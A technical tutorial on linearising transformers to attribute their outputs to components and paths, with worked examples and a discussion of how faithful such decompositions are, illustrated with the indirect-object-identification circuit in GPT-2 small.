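# Linearising a transformer to attribute its output to additive paths, and testing whether the result is faithful

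## What the method does and the background it needs

Decomposition-based attribution explains a single output of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It writes the score that the model gave to a word as a sum, with one term for each piece of the input or of the network. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained networks compute. It relies on the fact that the parts of a transformer add their outputs into a shared running total. Much of the computation is therefore addition and multiplication by fixed matrices, and a sum that passes through these operations stays a sum.

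Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues with "Mary". The model outputs a list of numbers called logits, one for each token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more probable as the continuation. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, subtracted the logit of the wrong name from that of the right name on 100,000 sentences of this type. The difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Attribution means working out how much of the difference on a given sentence came from each part of the input or the model, such as the token "Mary", the second "John", or some particular part of layer 9.

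### The parts of a decoder-only transformer

A decoder-only transformer predicts each next token from the tokens before it. It first turns every token into an embedding, a vector that it looks up in a table (768 numbers long in GPT-2 small, which also adds a vector for the token's position). This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Each layer then has two blocks, attention and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, and each block computes a vector from the stream and adds it back. In a notation close to that of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, with $x_i^{l}$ for the stream at position $i$ after layer $l$:

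$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(x_{\le i}^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \mathrm{MLP}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

The value of the residual stream at any depth is the embedding plus everything that earlier blocks have added, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

Attention is the only block that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel (12 per layer in GPT-2 small), and each head has four matrices: query, key, value and output. For a head whose query and key vectors have width $d_h$, the output at position $i$ is

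$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O, \qquad a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides them by their total, so the attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. Elhage and colleagues stressed that a head has two separable parts: the weights determine which positions it draws on, and the value and output matrices determine what it carries over from them. They also showed that joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying by one large matrix, the usual description of an attention layer, is the same as running each head alone and adding the outputs. Each head can therefore be treated as a term in a sum. Llama and many other recent models also rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, but a rotation is a linear map.

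The MLP works on one position at a time. In its plain form it computes $g(xW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$, where $g$ is a curved function such as GELU that acts on each number separately. Each of those numbers is a neuron, and the block's output is a sum over neurons of the neuron's activation times a fixed vector. Noam Shazeer tested gated versions in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), where a second projection of the same input multiplies the activations. The best known is SwiGLU:

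$$\big(\mathrm{Swish}(xW_G) \odot xW_U\big)W_D, \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. According to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families all adopted SwiGLU, so an attribution method that handles only GPT-2's plain MLP does not work on most of the models people now want to study.

Before each block, and once more before the output, the model normalises the stream. The $x$ in the formulas for heads and MLPs stands for the normalised vector. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. Newer models mostly use RMSNorm, which leaves out the centring. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write it as

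$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(z) = \frac{z}{\sigma(z)}G, \qquad \sigma(z) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_{k} z_k^2}$$

with $G$ a learned diagonal matrix and $d$ the length of the vector. The division matters for attribution because $\sigma$ depends on the whole stream. When one component adds a large vector, it can shrink what all the others contribute. After the final normalisation the unembedding matrix $W_U$ produces the logits: the logit of token $w$ is the dot product of the normalised stream with column $w$ of $W_U$.

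Attribution depends on how each operation treats a sum. Applying a linear operation to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each term and adding the results, so we can calculate each term's contribution to the output separately.

| Operation | Kind |
|---|---|
| Embedding, addition to the stream, value and output maps, the matrices inside an MLP, unembedding | Linear |
| Query–key score | Bilinear in the vectors at the two positions |
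| Attention weight times value vector | Bilinear in the weights and the values |
| Gate times second projection in SwiGLU | Bilinear in the two branches |
| Softmax, GELU, Swish, division by $\sigma$ | Neither |

Bias terms add constants, which need their own term in the sum. Bilinear means linear in each factor while the other is held fixed. The product in a gated MLP is not linear in the input, because both branches read the same vector. Doubling that vector would quadruple the product even if Swish were linear. The usual way to linearise everything below the first row is freezing, which means treating a quantity such as $a_{ij}$ or $\sigma$ as a constant at the value it took on this input. Freezing enough quantities makes the whole network linear while preserving its output on the original input.

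The newest architectures differ from this structure in places. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes hybrid designs as mainstream, such as OLMo3, with three sliding-window attention layers for every full attention layer, and Qwen3.5, with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every full attention layer. Sliding-window attention is ordinary attention over a shorter stretch of text, so it needs no change to the method. Gated DeltaNet is a recurrent layer with multiplicative gates, so it needs its own linearisation.

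A few models don't use a plain sum. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a scheme called Attention Residuals replaces it with a weighted sum of earlier outputs. The weights come from a softmax over depth, which *Depth Memory* (2026) describes as comparing a learned query for each layer with every earlier output. In principle, the method only needs to freeze one more set of weights to handle this.

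### Ablation, patching, and two kinds of effect

Ablation is an alternative to decomposing a prediction. It replaces a component's output with zero, an average, or its value on another input, then runs the rest of the model to see how the prediction changes. Zero is somewhat arbitrary, since later components may rely on the component's usual average output. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and instead replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that used the same template but three unrelated names. This removes the information about who is who and keeps the grammar.

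Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the experimenter runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one activation, such as the output of one MLP, overwritten by the saved value. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, that MLP carries information about the landmark. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so components that deal only with the language or the request for a location don't affect the result. Patching in activations from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would instead pick out the components that track language. The prompts and the measured quantity determine what the test detects, so they need to be chosen carefully.

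Patching needs a separate forward pass for every component, which is much of the reason for wanting a decomposition. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so patching the heads alone takes 1,024 runs for each pair of prompts. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) say this amount of computation motivated their method, which scores all components with one forward and one backward pass.

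An intervention can also measure two different things. Suppose an experimenter changes a component's output at the last position from $a$ to $\tilde a$. The total effect is the change in the logit when everything after the component recomputes. The direct effect is the change when all other components keep their original outputs, so that the only route left is the residual stream itself. McGrath and colleagues show that with $\sigma$ also fixed, the direct effect on the logit of token $w$ is

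$$\left[\frac{\tilde a - a}{\sigma}\, G W_U\right]_w$$

For $\tilde a = 0$ this is, up to sign, the component's direct logit attribution, which is the projection of its output onto the token's unembedding vector. Computing it requires no intervention. Only components at the last position directly affect the prediction there, so a head's output at the word "John" can affect that prediction only through at least one later attention head.

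The direct and total effects of removing a component can differ by any amount. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has input $u$, a component $x = u$, and output $y = x + f(x,u)$, where $f$ is zero when $x$ equals $u$ and equals $u$ otherwise. With $u = 3$, the output is 3 and all of it comes from $x$. Setting $x$ to zero has a direct effect of −3 on the output, but it also raises $f$ from 0 to 3, so the total effect is zero.

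### The indirect object identification task

The sentence about Mary and John is an example of indirect object identification (IOI), a task used in a large share of the tests of attribution methods. Two names appear, one of them appears again as the giver, and the right continuation is the other name. A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and give the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small does this and found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes.

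Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write into the stream that this name has occurred before, and where. Induction Heads, with help from Previous Token Heads, supply the same signal by another route. Four S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) carry the signal to the final token, "to", where it changes the queries of the Name Mover Heads so that they attend less to "John". The Name Movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head), then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name into the output. Two Negative Name Movers, 10.7 and 11.10, lower that name's score, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident. The seventh class is the Backup Name Movers, eight heads that copy the name mainly when the regular Name Movers are missing.

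The S-Inhibition Heads steer where other heads attend. When Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with the two names' roles exchanged, the average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favoured "John". Any method that holds the attention weights constant attributes none of this effect to the S-Inhibition Heads.

GPT-2 small is very small by present standards and the IOI task is narrow, but researchers still use the task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the circuit in GPT-2 Medium, where the head with the largest measured effect was a negative one. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) ran the task on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

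### Why an exact sum is not enough

A decomposition is complete if its terms add up to the quantity it explains. It is faithful to the degree that the terms predict what interventions do to the unfrozen model. Completeness is easy to achieve and check, but it does not guarantee faithfulness. The standard example comes from IOI. The three Name Movers have the largest positive direct effects on the logit difference of any heads in GPT-2 small, yet when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once, the difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. A list of direct contributions can therefore be correct for the original run and still predict poorly what happens when those heads are removed.

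Wang and colleagues suspected that networks compensate for ablated parts because of dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found the same compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Across 1,209 factual prompts, direct and ablation-based measures of importance disagreed in most layers. In the middle layers, the rest of the network made up for roughly 70% of what an ablation removed.

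The compensation can reverse the ranking of heads by measured effect. On GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an effect of 0.14 from patching the Name Movers and 0.74 from patching their backups. When they averaged over runs that held some of the later heads at their original values, the effect was 1.16 for the Name Movers and 0.60 for their backups.

Attributions can disagree with ablation effects even without backup heads. Suppose a logit is the product of two signals, 2 and 3. Removing either one loses the whole 6, so the two ablation effects add up to 12. A complete attribution must sum to 6, so it cannot match both. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a related, more general result about attributions to input features that are complete relative to a baseline and that handle each feature separately when the model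 is purely additive. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, such attributions can do no better than random guessing at whether raising a feature would raise the output. This is a worst-case result over a whole class of models, so how well a given decomposition does on a given transformer still has to be tested by experiment.

To analyse the Mary sentence, an analyst would first choose a target, such as the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John", and the pieces to attribute it to, which could be the tokens, the 144 heads and 12 MLPs, or chains of these. The analyst would then replace the nonlinear operations with linear ones that give the same values on this sentence, and choose a rule for dividing the product wherever two signals multiply. The next step is to calculate the contributions, working forwards from the input or backwards from the target. Finally, the analyst would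 test the result by ablating or patching pieces of the unfrozen model and comparing the change in the target with what the terms predicted.

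## Writing the output as a sum of components and paths

The easiest pieces to use are the components themselves. At the last position, the final residual stream is the embedding $e$ plus the outputs of all heads and MLPs, so the logit difference between two tokens $y$ and $y'$ splits in the same way:

$$z_y - z_{y'} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(e\,w + \sum_h a_h w + \sum_l m_l w\Big), \qquad w = G\big(W_U^{(y)} - W_U^{(y')}\big)$$

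Here $a_h$ is the output of head $h$, $m_l$ is the output of MLP $l$, and $W_U^{(y)}$ is the unembedding column for token $y$. The divisor $\sigma$ is the same in every term, so the sum is exact. Each term is one component's direct logit attribution.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies this decomposition to Qwen3-4B, on prompts with twelve labelled examples and a final unlabelled one. The labels are invented, so the model has to infer their meaning from the prompt. The correct label's logit was higher than the alternative's by 0.68 nats on average (a nat is one unit of logit). Attention in layers 30–35 contributed +0.66 to this margin, attention in layers 21–29 contributed +0.14, and the late MLPs contributed −0.11. The summed contributions matched the model's actual margin with a mean error of 0.045 nats, probably due to rounding.

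Nearly all of the direct contribution to the margin comes from the last six layers, but patching shows that earlier layers also have a large effect. Replacing the final example with one from the other class moved the margin by −1.33 nats. Patching in only the attention outputs of layers 21–29 from the altered prompt moved it by −1.10, although the direct contributions of those layers had changed by only −0.36. Direct logit attribution understates their effect because it credits whichever component writes the information last. Heads in the middle layers collect the labels from the examples, and heads in the last six layers copy them into the logits.

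In *Direct logit attribution*, Wendler (2024) writes $R(a)$ for what the later blocks compute from a head's output $a$. The head gets credit only for $aW_U$, and the later blocks get credit for $R(a)W_U$.

Fixing $\sigma$ also means that the formula above gives credit to components that only lengthen the stream. These components don't change the logits, because under RMSNorm a logit depends on the stream's direction and not on its length. *READ* (2026), a paper on attribution in video models, found that 32–44% of the readout direction was responsible for such credit.

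### Multiplying out an attention-only network

A head's output depends on a stream that is itself a sum, so the analyst can split each term further. Elhage and colleagues did this for transformers without MLPs or normalisation. They froze the attention weights. If the rows of $X$ are the stream vectors at all positions, a layer then computes

$$X \;\mapsto\; X + \sum_h A^h X M^h, \qquad M^h = W_V^h W_O^h$$

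where $A^h$ is the fixed matrix of attention weights. This is linear in $X$. Writing $\mathcal{A}_l$ for the sum over the heads of layer $l$, the whole network is the product $(I+\mathcal{A}_L)\cdots(I+\mathcal{A}_1)$ applied to the embeddings $X_0$, followed by the unembedding. With two layers of one head each, it multiplies out to

$$X_0W_U + A^1X_0M^1W_U + A^2X_0M^2W_U + A^2A^1X_0M^1M^2W_U$$

Each path has one term. The direct path, $X_0W_U$, goes through no head and can only express which token tends to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Two terms pass through one head each. In the remaining term, the second head moves what the first head has already moved. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. It has its own attention pattern, $A^2A^1$, and matrix, $M^1M^2$. If both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens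 back.

An example with one number in the stream shows how this differs from direct logit attribution. Let the input be 1. Layer 1 multiplies what it reads by 0.5, layer 2 multiplies what it reads by −0.4, and each adds its result to the stream:

$$(1+0.5)(1-0.4) = 1 + 0.5 - 0.4 - 0.2 = 0.9$$

Direct logit attribution has three terms instead of four: 1 for the input, 0.5 for layer 1, and −0.6 for layer 2, which receives 1.5 as input. If we remove layer 1 and run the network again, the output is $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$. It falls by 0.3 rather than 0.5 because removing layer 1 also removes the path through both layers, which contributed −0.2.

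In a linear network, the total effect of removing a component is the sum of all the paths through it, so the path expansion predicts the effects of ablations that direct logit attribution gets wrong. In a real transformer, this works only to the extent that the ablation would leave the frozen quantities unchanged. Ablating the S-Inhibition Heads in the IOI circuit would change them, because those heads act by changing where the Name Movers attend.

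The matrix $M^1M^2$ contains the product $W_O^1W_V^2$, which links the output of one head to the value input of another. Elhage and colleagues call products of this kind virtual weights. Any earlier component has virtual weights to any later one, however many layers lie between them, because the residual stream carries the earlier output forward unchanged. A later head has three sets, one each for its queries, keys and values, while a later MLP has one. Virtual weights don't depend on the prompt, so they show which connections a model could use but not which ones it uses on a given prompt.

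These products are also easy to get wrong. Elhage and colleagues measured their size in a two-layer model and at first found only one significant kind of connection, from a single first-layer head to the keys of some second-layer heads. This result was wrong because of a fault in the matrix library. The corrected figure shows more connections, including one from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

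### How many paths there are

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) derived the same expansion in *Attention is not all you need* and counted its terms. At each layer a path either goes through one of $H$ heads or skips the layer, so $L$ layers give $(H+1)^L$ paths. An attention-only network with the shape of GPT-2 small, 12 layers of 12 heads, has $13^{12}$ paths, or about $2.3\times10^{13}$.

The number of paths through exactly $k$ heads is $\binom{L}{k}H^k$. This network has 144 paths through one head, 9,504 through two and 380,160 through three. More than three quarters of all its paths go through 11 or 12 heads.

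Tracking token positions multiplies the number of paths again. In a 14-token sentence, a path through two heads to the last position can take 105 routes, depending on which token each head reads from. The paths also overlap heavily. Each head lies on one path in thirteen, so removing one head removes about 1.8 trillion paths.

Nobody can inspect that many terms, so analysts who work with paths keep only the largest. Dong and colleagues give some reason to expect long paths to matter less. They proved that, under certain bounds on the weights, the output of a chain of single heads becomes nearly identical at every position as the chain gets longer, so a long path can carry little information specific to one token.

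Elhage and colleagues measured the long paths as a group, without listing them. They first ran the model and recorded its attention patterns. In a second run, they fixed attention to those patterns and saved each head's output, but added zero to the stream in its place, which leaves only the direct path. In a third run, they added the outputs saved from the second, which brings in all paths through one head. Each further run allows paths through one more head. The difference in loss between successive runs is the contribution of paths of a given length. In their two-layer model, the virtual attention heads made little difference, although they thought these might matter more in larger models.

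### Why an MLP blocks the expansion

A block with an MLP can't be multiplied out in the same way, into the identity plus attention plus the MLP plus the MLP applied to attention, because an MLP's output on a sum isn't the sum of its outputs on the parts. Suppose the MLP squares its input, the stream holds 1 and attention adds 0.5. The MLP then outputs $1.5^2 = 2.25$, but applying it to each part and adding the results gives $1^2 + 0.5^2 = 1.25$. The difference of 1 is the cross term $2\times1\times0.5$, which depends on both parts.

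The residual stream is still the sum of the components' outputs, so direct logit attribution works as before. You can also still draw the network as a tree with a separate branch for every route from input to output, but the output isn't the sum of the branches because they interact inside the nonlinear functions.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, drew this tree for image classifiers. A path either enters or skips each block, so a network with $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths. Deleting a single block from a trained 54-block network barely changed its accuracy, except for a modest loss when the block was one that shrinks the image. Deleting any layer of VGG, a network without skip connections, reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting 10 blocks from the residual network left about one path in a thousand, yet the error was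 still only around 0.2. They concluded that the paths behave like an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are averaged.

The deletions are good evidence of redundancy, but not that the output is a sum over paths, because the surviving paths share blocks whose inputs change after a deletion.

The path count is exact for gradients because the derivative of the network is the product of factors $(I + J_l)$, where $J_l$ is the derivative of block $l$ at the current input. This product expands into a sum over paths, just as the attention-only network does. Veit and colleagues found that most of the gradient in a 110-layer network came from paths only 10–34 layers deep.

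Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, worked out what the forward expansion should look like. They multiply each block $F_i$ by a small factor $\lambda$ and expand in powers of it:

$$z + \lambda\sum_i F_i(z) + \lambda^2\sum_{i<j}F_j'(z)F_i(z) + O(\lambda^3)$$

The term for a pair of blocks applies the derivative of the later block, not the block itself, to the output of the earlier one. In the squaring example, this gives $1 + 2\times0.5 = 2$ for the MLP, which leaves 0.25 for the higher-order terms. A standard transformer has $\lambda = 1$, so the formula does not guarantee that the higher-order terms are small. They also involve higher derivatives of the blocks, which are hard to interpret.

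Jet expansions are a more flexible version of the same idea. A jet is a truncated Taylor series with its centre left open as a variable. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, expand each nonlinear block around every term of the stream that feeds it and take a weighted average of the results. For a block $\gamma$ that reads $x_0 + x_1$,

$$\gamma(x_0+x_1) = w_0\,J^k\gamma(x_0) + w_1\,J^k\gamma(x_1) + \delta$$

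where $J^k\gamma(x_0)$ is the Taylor series of order $k$ around $x_0$, evaluated at $x_0 + x_1$. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, and the remainder $\delta$ is whatever is left over. Repeating this at every block gives $2^L$ paths and a remainder.

In the squaring example, the first-order series around 1 gives 2 and the series around 0.5 gives 1.25. Equal weights split the output 2.25 into 1, 0.625 and a remainder of 0.625. Putting all the weight on the centre at 1 splits it into 2, 0 and a remainder of 0.25. Both splits are exact, but they assign different amounts to the path from the attention layer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their expansions aren't unique and treat the order and weights as settings to choose.

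For ReLU, which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, first-order jets can be exact if the weights may depend on the input. For other models, the size of the remainder has to be measured. Chen and colleagues report that the logits from the expansion point in nearly the same direction as the model's own, with a cosine similarity of 0.993 in an example on GPT-Neo 2.7B, but this comparison tests only the total and not the individual paths.

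In *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) also tested some individual components. They used short paths through single MLPs to list which next tokens each MLP favours, such as "-ing" word endings, and then ablated the MLPs. Ablating each of nine MLPs in OLMo-7B and Llama-2-7B lowered the relevant logits by between 0.58 and 14.61. For four attention heads in the first block of OLMo-7B, the drops were only 0.0001 to 0.157. The logits fell as predicted every time, but some of these effects are too small to confirm much about what the heads do.

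### Logit, logit difference or probability

The formula at the start of this section uses a logit difference as its target, although a single logit would be simpler. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so part of any single logit has nothing to do with the prediction.

This matters when an experimenter removes components, because the stream's norm shrinks, the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and all the logits grow together. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) compared the drop in the predicted token's logit with the drop in its margin over the strongest competitor. In a model he trained, the two changes differed in sign in 3% of cases at the median number of removals. In models trained by others, this figure reached 45%. In the released GPT-2, the measured effect on raw logits had the opposite sign to the predicted effect.

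In the Mary sentence, a component that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally contributes nothing to their difference, even if it is the reason the model predicts a name at all. An analyst who wants to study that step should compare "Mary" with a word that isn't a name.

People usually want to explain probabilities, but these aren't linear in the logits. In a choice between two tokens, adding 2 to the logit difference raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but raises one of 99% only to 99.9%. The same contribution can therefore change the probability a lot or very little, depending on what the other components contribute.

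*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) points out that logits can reveal components that push an answer down, whereas the resulting probabilities may all be near zero. It also notes that probabilities are comparable across models and distinguish a change in one token from a shift across the whole vocabulary. The choice between logits and probabilities can also change where an effect appears to be. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts and found that the last token of the subject appeared more important when the effect was measured by probability than by logit difference.

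It is possible to split a probability exactly. Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, starts from the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the stream at an intermediate layer. Let $f(h)$ be the probability that this gives the target token when the stream is $h$. Nguyen picks a series of layers and integrates the gradient of $f$ along straight lines from each chosen state to the next. The integral over each segment equals the change in $f$ between its ends, so the total is

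$$f(h_{\text{final}}) - f(h_{\text{base}}) = \sum_j \big[f(h_{L_j}) - f(h_{L_{j-1}})\big]$$

where the baseline $h_{\text{base}}$ is an average state over the sequence. The attribution to a layer is thus the difference between two successive logit-lens readings. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answers a question about the capital of Vietnam, 0.59 of the probability of "anoi", the second half of "Hanoi", appears in the final layer. For the word "capital", 0.96 appears at layer 12. But 12 was the earliest layer listed, so that figure includes everything from the layers below it.

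In any series of readings, the successive differences add up exactly to the total change, so the exactness of IG-Lens isn't evidence that it identifies which layers determine the model's output. IG-Lens also leaves out everything a layer contributes through later blocks. Nguyen acknowledges this and recommends direct logit attribution to readers who want a layer's total effect, but that method leaves out these contributions too. He proposes using ablation to test whether the layers with large attributions are the ones that matter, but hasn't reported any results yet.

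### The choice of pieces

Even after the target is fixed, the same output has many exact decompositions. The example with layers 0.5 and −0.4 has four paths, and an analyst who wants one number per layer has to decide how to assign the contribution of the path through both.

| Rule | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit each path to the last layer on it (direct logit attribution) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.9 |
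| Credit each path to the first layer on it | 1 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| Fall in output when the layer is removed | – | 0.3 | −0.6 | – |

Both ways of assigning credit are complete, but each matches the ablation effect of only one layer. Using the ablation effects as the contributions would count the −0.2 path against both layers, giving $1 + 0.3 - 0.6 = 0.7$. The network is already linear, so better linearisation can't remove this problem.

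The output can also be split more finely than by head, because each head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits direct logit attribution by layer, head and source position, then adds up the terms for each span of the prompt. Above the first layer, these totals aren't quite attributions to input tokens, because earlier heads have moved information between positions. By layer 9, for example, the stream at the second "John" already holds information from the first "John". Attributing the output to input words requires following the paths back to the embeddings.

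When a model's output is split into many small components, the number that matter depends on how the total is defined. Oskin split the predictions of his model, which has the architecture of GPT-2 small, into contributions from 46,080 neurons and attention channels, and counted how many of the largest it takes to reach 90% of the total. The median was 53 for the net sum, 11,974 for the sum of the positive contributions alone, and 23,971 for the sum of absolute values. The counts differ because most of the contributions cancel in the net sum.

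Oskin then removed the 4, 16 or 64 components with the largest contributions, which lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42–50% of the sum of their contributions. He attributes the shortfall to self-repair, the same kind of compensation that follows the removal of the Name Movers. Some of the shortfall may arise more simply, because later layers already cancelled part of these contributions before the removal. In the two-layer example, layer 2 applies the same multiplier of −0.4 before and after layer 1 is removed, so the output falls by only 60% of layer 1's direct contribution.

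## Making normalisation, attention and activation functions linear at one input

In the squaring example, the MLP's output on 1 + 0.5 contained a cross term that depended on both parts. Freezing removes the cross term by treating one copy of the input as a constant. Squaring 1.5 means multiplying it by 1.5. If we hold that multiplier fixed, the part 1 contributes 1.5 and the part 0.5 contributes 0.75, which add up to the correct 2.25.

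This works for every nonlinear operation in a transformer, because we can write each of them as a linear map applied to the input, where the map itself depends on the input:

$$f(x) = A(x)\,x$$

The analyst runs the model once, records $A(x)$ and keeps it fixed. A piece $u$ of the input then gets the credit $A(x)u$. If we instead remove $u$ from the real model and let $A$ recompute, the output falls by

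$$f(x) - f(x-u) = A(x)\,u + \big[A(x) - A(x-u)\big](x-u)$$

The second term, the change in the multiplier times the remaining input, is the error of the frozen prediction. In the squaring example, removing 0.5 lowers the output by 1.25. The frozen credit accounts for 0.75 of this, and the other 0.5 arises because the multiplier drops from 1.5 to 1. The credits always sum exactly to the output, so faithfulness depends on how much the multiplier changes when we remove part of the input.

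### Normalisation

For RMSNorm the multiplier is $G/\sigma(x)$, so freezing means holding $\sigma$ at its original value. Direct logit attribution already does this at the final normalisation. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, worked out the equivalent for LayerNorm in BERT and RoBERTa, two models that fill in masked words. If the input $y$ is a sum of pieces $y_j$, then

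$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \sum_j \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $m$ is the mean of a vector's entries, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the centring step splits without any freezing. Only $s(y)$ has to stay fixed. Kobayashi and colleagues describe the split as free of approximation, and the total is indeed exact. But every term contains $s(y)$, which depends on all the other pieces.

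Suppose RMSNorm is applied to the vector $x = (3, 4)$, with $G$ equal to the identity. Then $\sigma = \sqrt{12.5} \approx 3.54$ and the normalised vector is (0.85, 1.13). We can split $x$ into (3, 0) and (0, 4), which contribute (0.85, 0) and (0, 1.13) when $\sigma$ is frozen. If we remove (3, 0) and recompute $\sigma$, it falls to 2.83 and the second coordinate rises from 1.13 to 1.41. With $\sigma$ frozen, the second coordinate stays at 1.13, so the decomposition misses the 0.28 reduction that (3, 0) causes in that coordinate.

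How much this matters depends on the size of the piece. Suppose $u$ is at right angles to the rest of the vector and makes up a fraction $p$ of its squared length. Removing $u$ then multiplies everything else by $1/\sqrt{1-p}$. In the example, $p$ is 9/25, so the factor is 1.25. Removing a piece with 1% of the squared length changes the rest by 0.5%, but removing one with half of it changes the rest by 41%. Freezing $\sigma$ is therefore fairly safe for a component that writes a small vector, and much less safe for a large group of components or one that dominates the stream.

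At the final normalisation, the error rescales all the logits together, so it doesn't change which token has the highest logit. Before an attention or MLP block, it changes the attention scores and the activations, and these changes carry into later layers. A model trained without normalisation has no such error.

It might seem simpler to skip the freezing and multiply each piece by the ordinary gradient. For RMSNorm, this loses the entire total. Multiplying $x$ by a positive constant leaves the normalised vector unchanged, so the derivative in the direction of $x$ must be zero. With $G$ again equal to the identity, the matrix of derivatives is

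$$J(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(I - \frac{x x^\top}{d\,\sigma^2}\right), \qquad J(x)\,x = \frac{1}{\sigma}(x - x) = 0$$

because $x^\top x = d\sigma^2$. For $x = (3, 4)$, the gradient of the second coordinate is (−0.136, 0.102). The piece (3, 0) gets −0.41 and the piece (0, 4) gets +0.41, so the credits sum to 0 for a coordinate whose value is 1.13.

A transformer normalises the stream just before the unembedding, so gradient times input sums to zero over all the terms of the final stream, for every logit and every prompt (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator). The same is true of LayerNorm, because its learned shift is a constant and adds nothing to the gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) call this problem "relevance collapse" in *RelP* and solve it by treating the denominator as a constant.

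Unlike the frozen rule, the gradient correctly gives (3, 0) a negative influence on the second coordinate, although −0.41 overstates the real −0.28. Freezing $\sigma$ gives a complete sum but leaves out this competition between pieces.

Kobayashi and colleagues used their split to estimate how much each attention block in BERT-base mixes in information from other positions. Going by attention weights alone, other positions accounted for 97.1% of a token's new vector on average. When they measured the lengths of the pieces instead and included the residual connection, the share was 22.3%, and with LayerNorm as well it was 18.8%. The frozen denominator divides every piece by the same number, so it doesn't affect the share. The drop from 22.3% to 18.8% must therefore come from the centring and from $\gamma$, which shrink some directions more than others.

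### Attention weights

If the attention weights $a_{ij}$ stay at their recorded values, a head is linear in the vectors it reads, so any split of those vectors passes straight through it. Suppose each vector $x_j$ is already a sum of pieces $x_{j\leftarrow k}$, where $k$ is the input token that a piece came from. The part of the head's output that belongs to token $k$ is then

$$h_{i\leftarrow k} = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_{j\leftarrow k} W_V W_O$$

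*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz et al., 2023) applied this rule at every layer of BERT to follow each input word through the whole network. The formula doesn't treat the vector at position $j$ as if it were still word $j$.

Freezing the attention weights leaves out any effect a piece has on where the head attends. Suppose a head reads from two positions with scores 2.2 and 0, so that the weights are about 0.9 and 0.1, and the values at those positions are 2 and 0. The head outputs 1.8. Suppose also that one piece of the query vector is responsible for the whole score of 2.2. Without it, both scores are 0, the weights are equal and the output falls to 1. The frozen rule predicts no change, because the piece affects only the weights. The S-Inhibition Heads in the IOI circuit act in this way, by changing where later heads attend.

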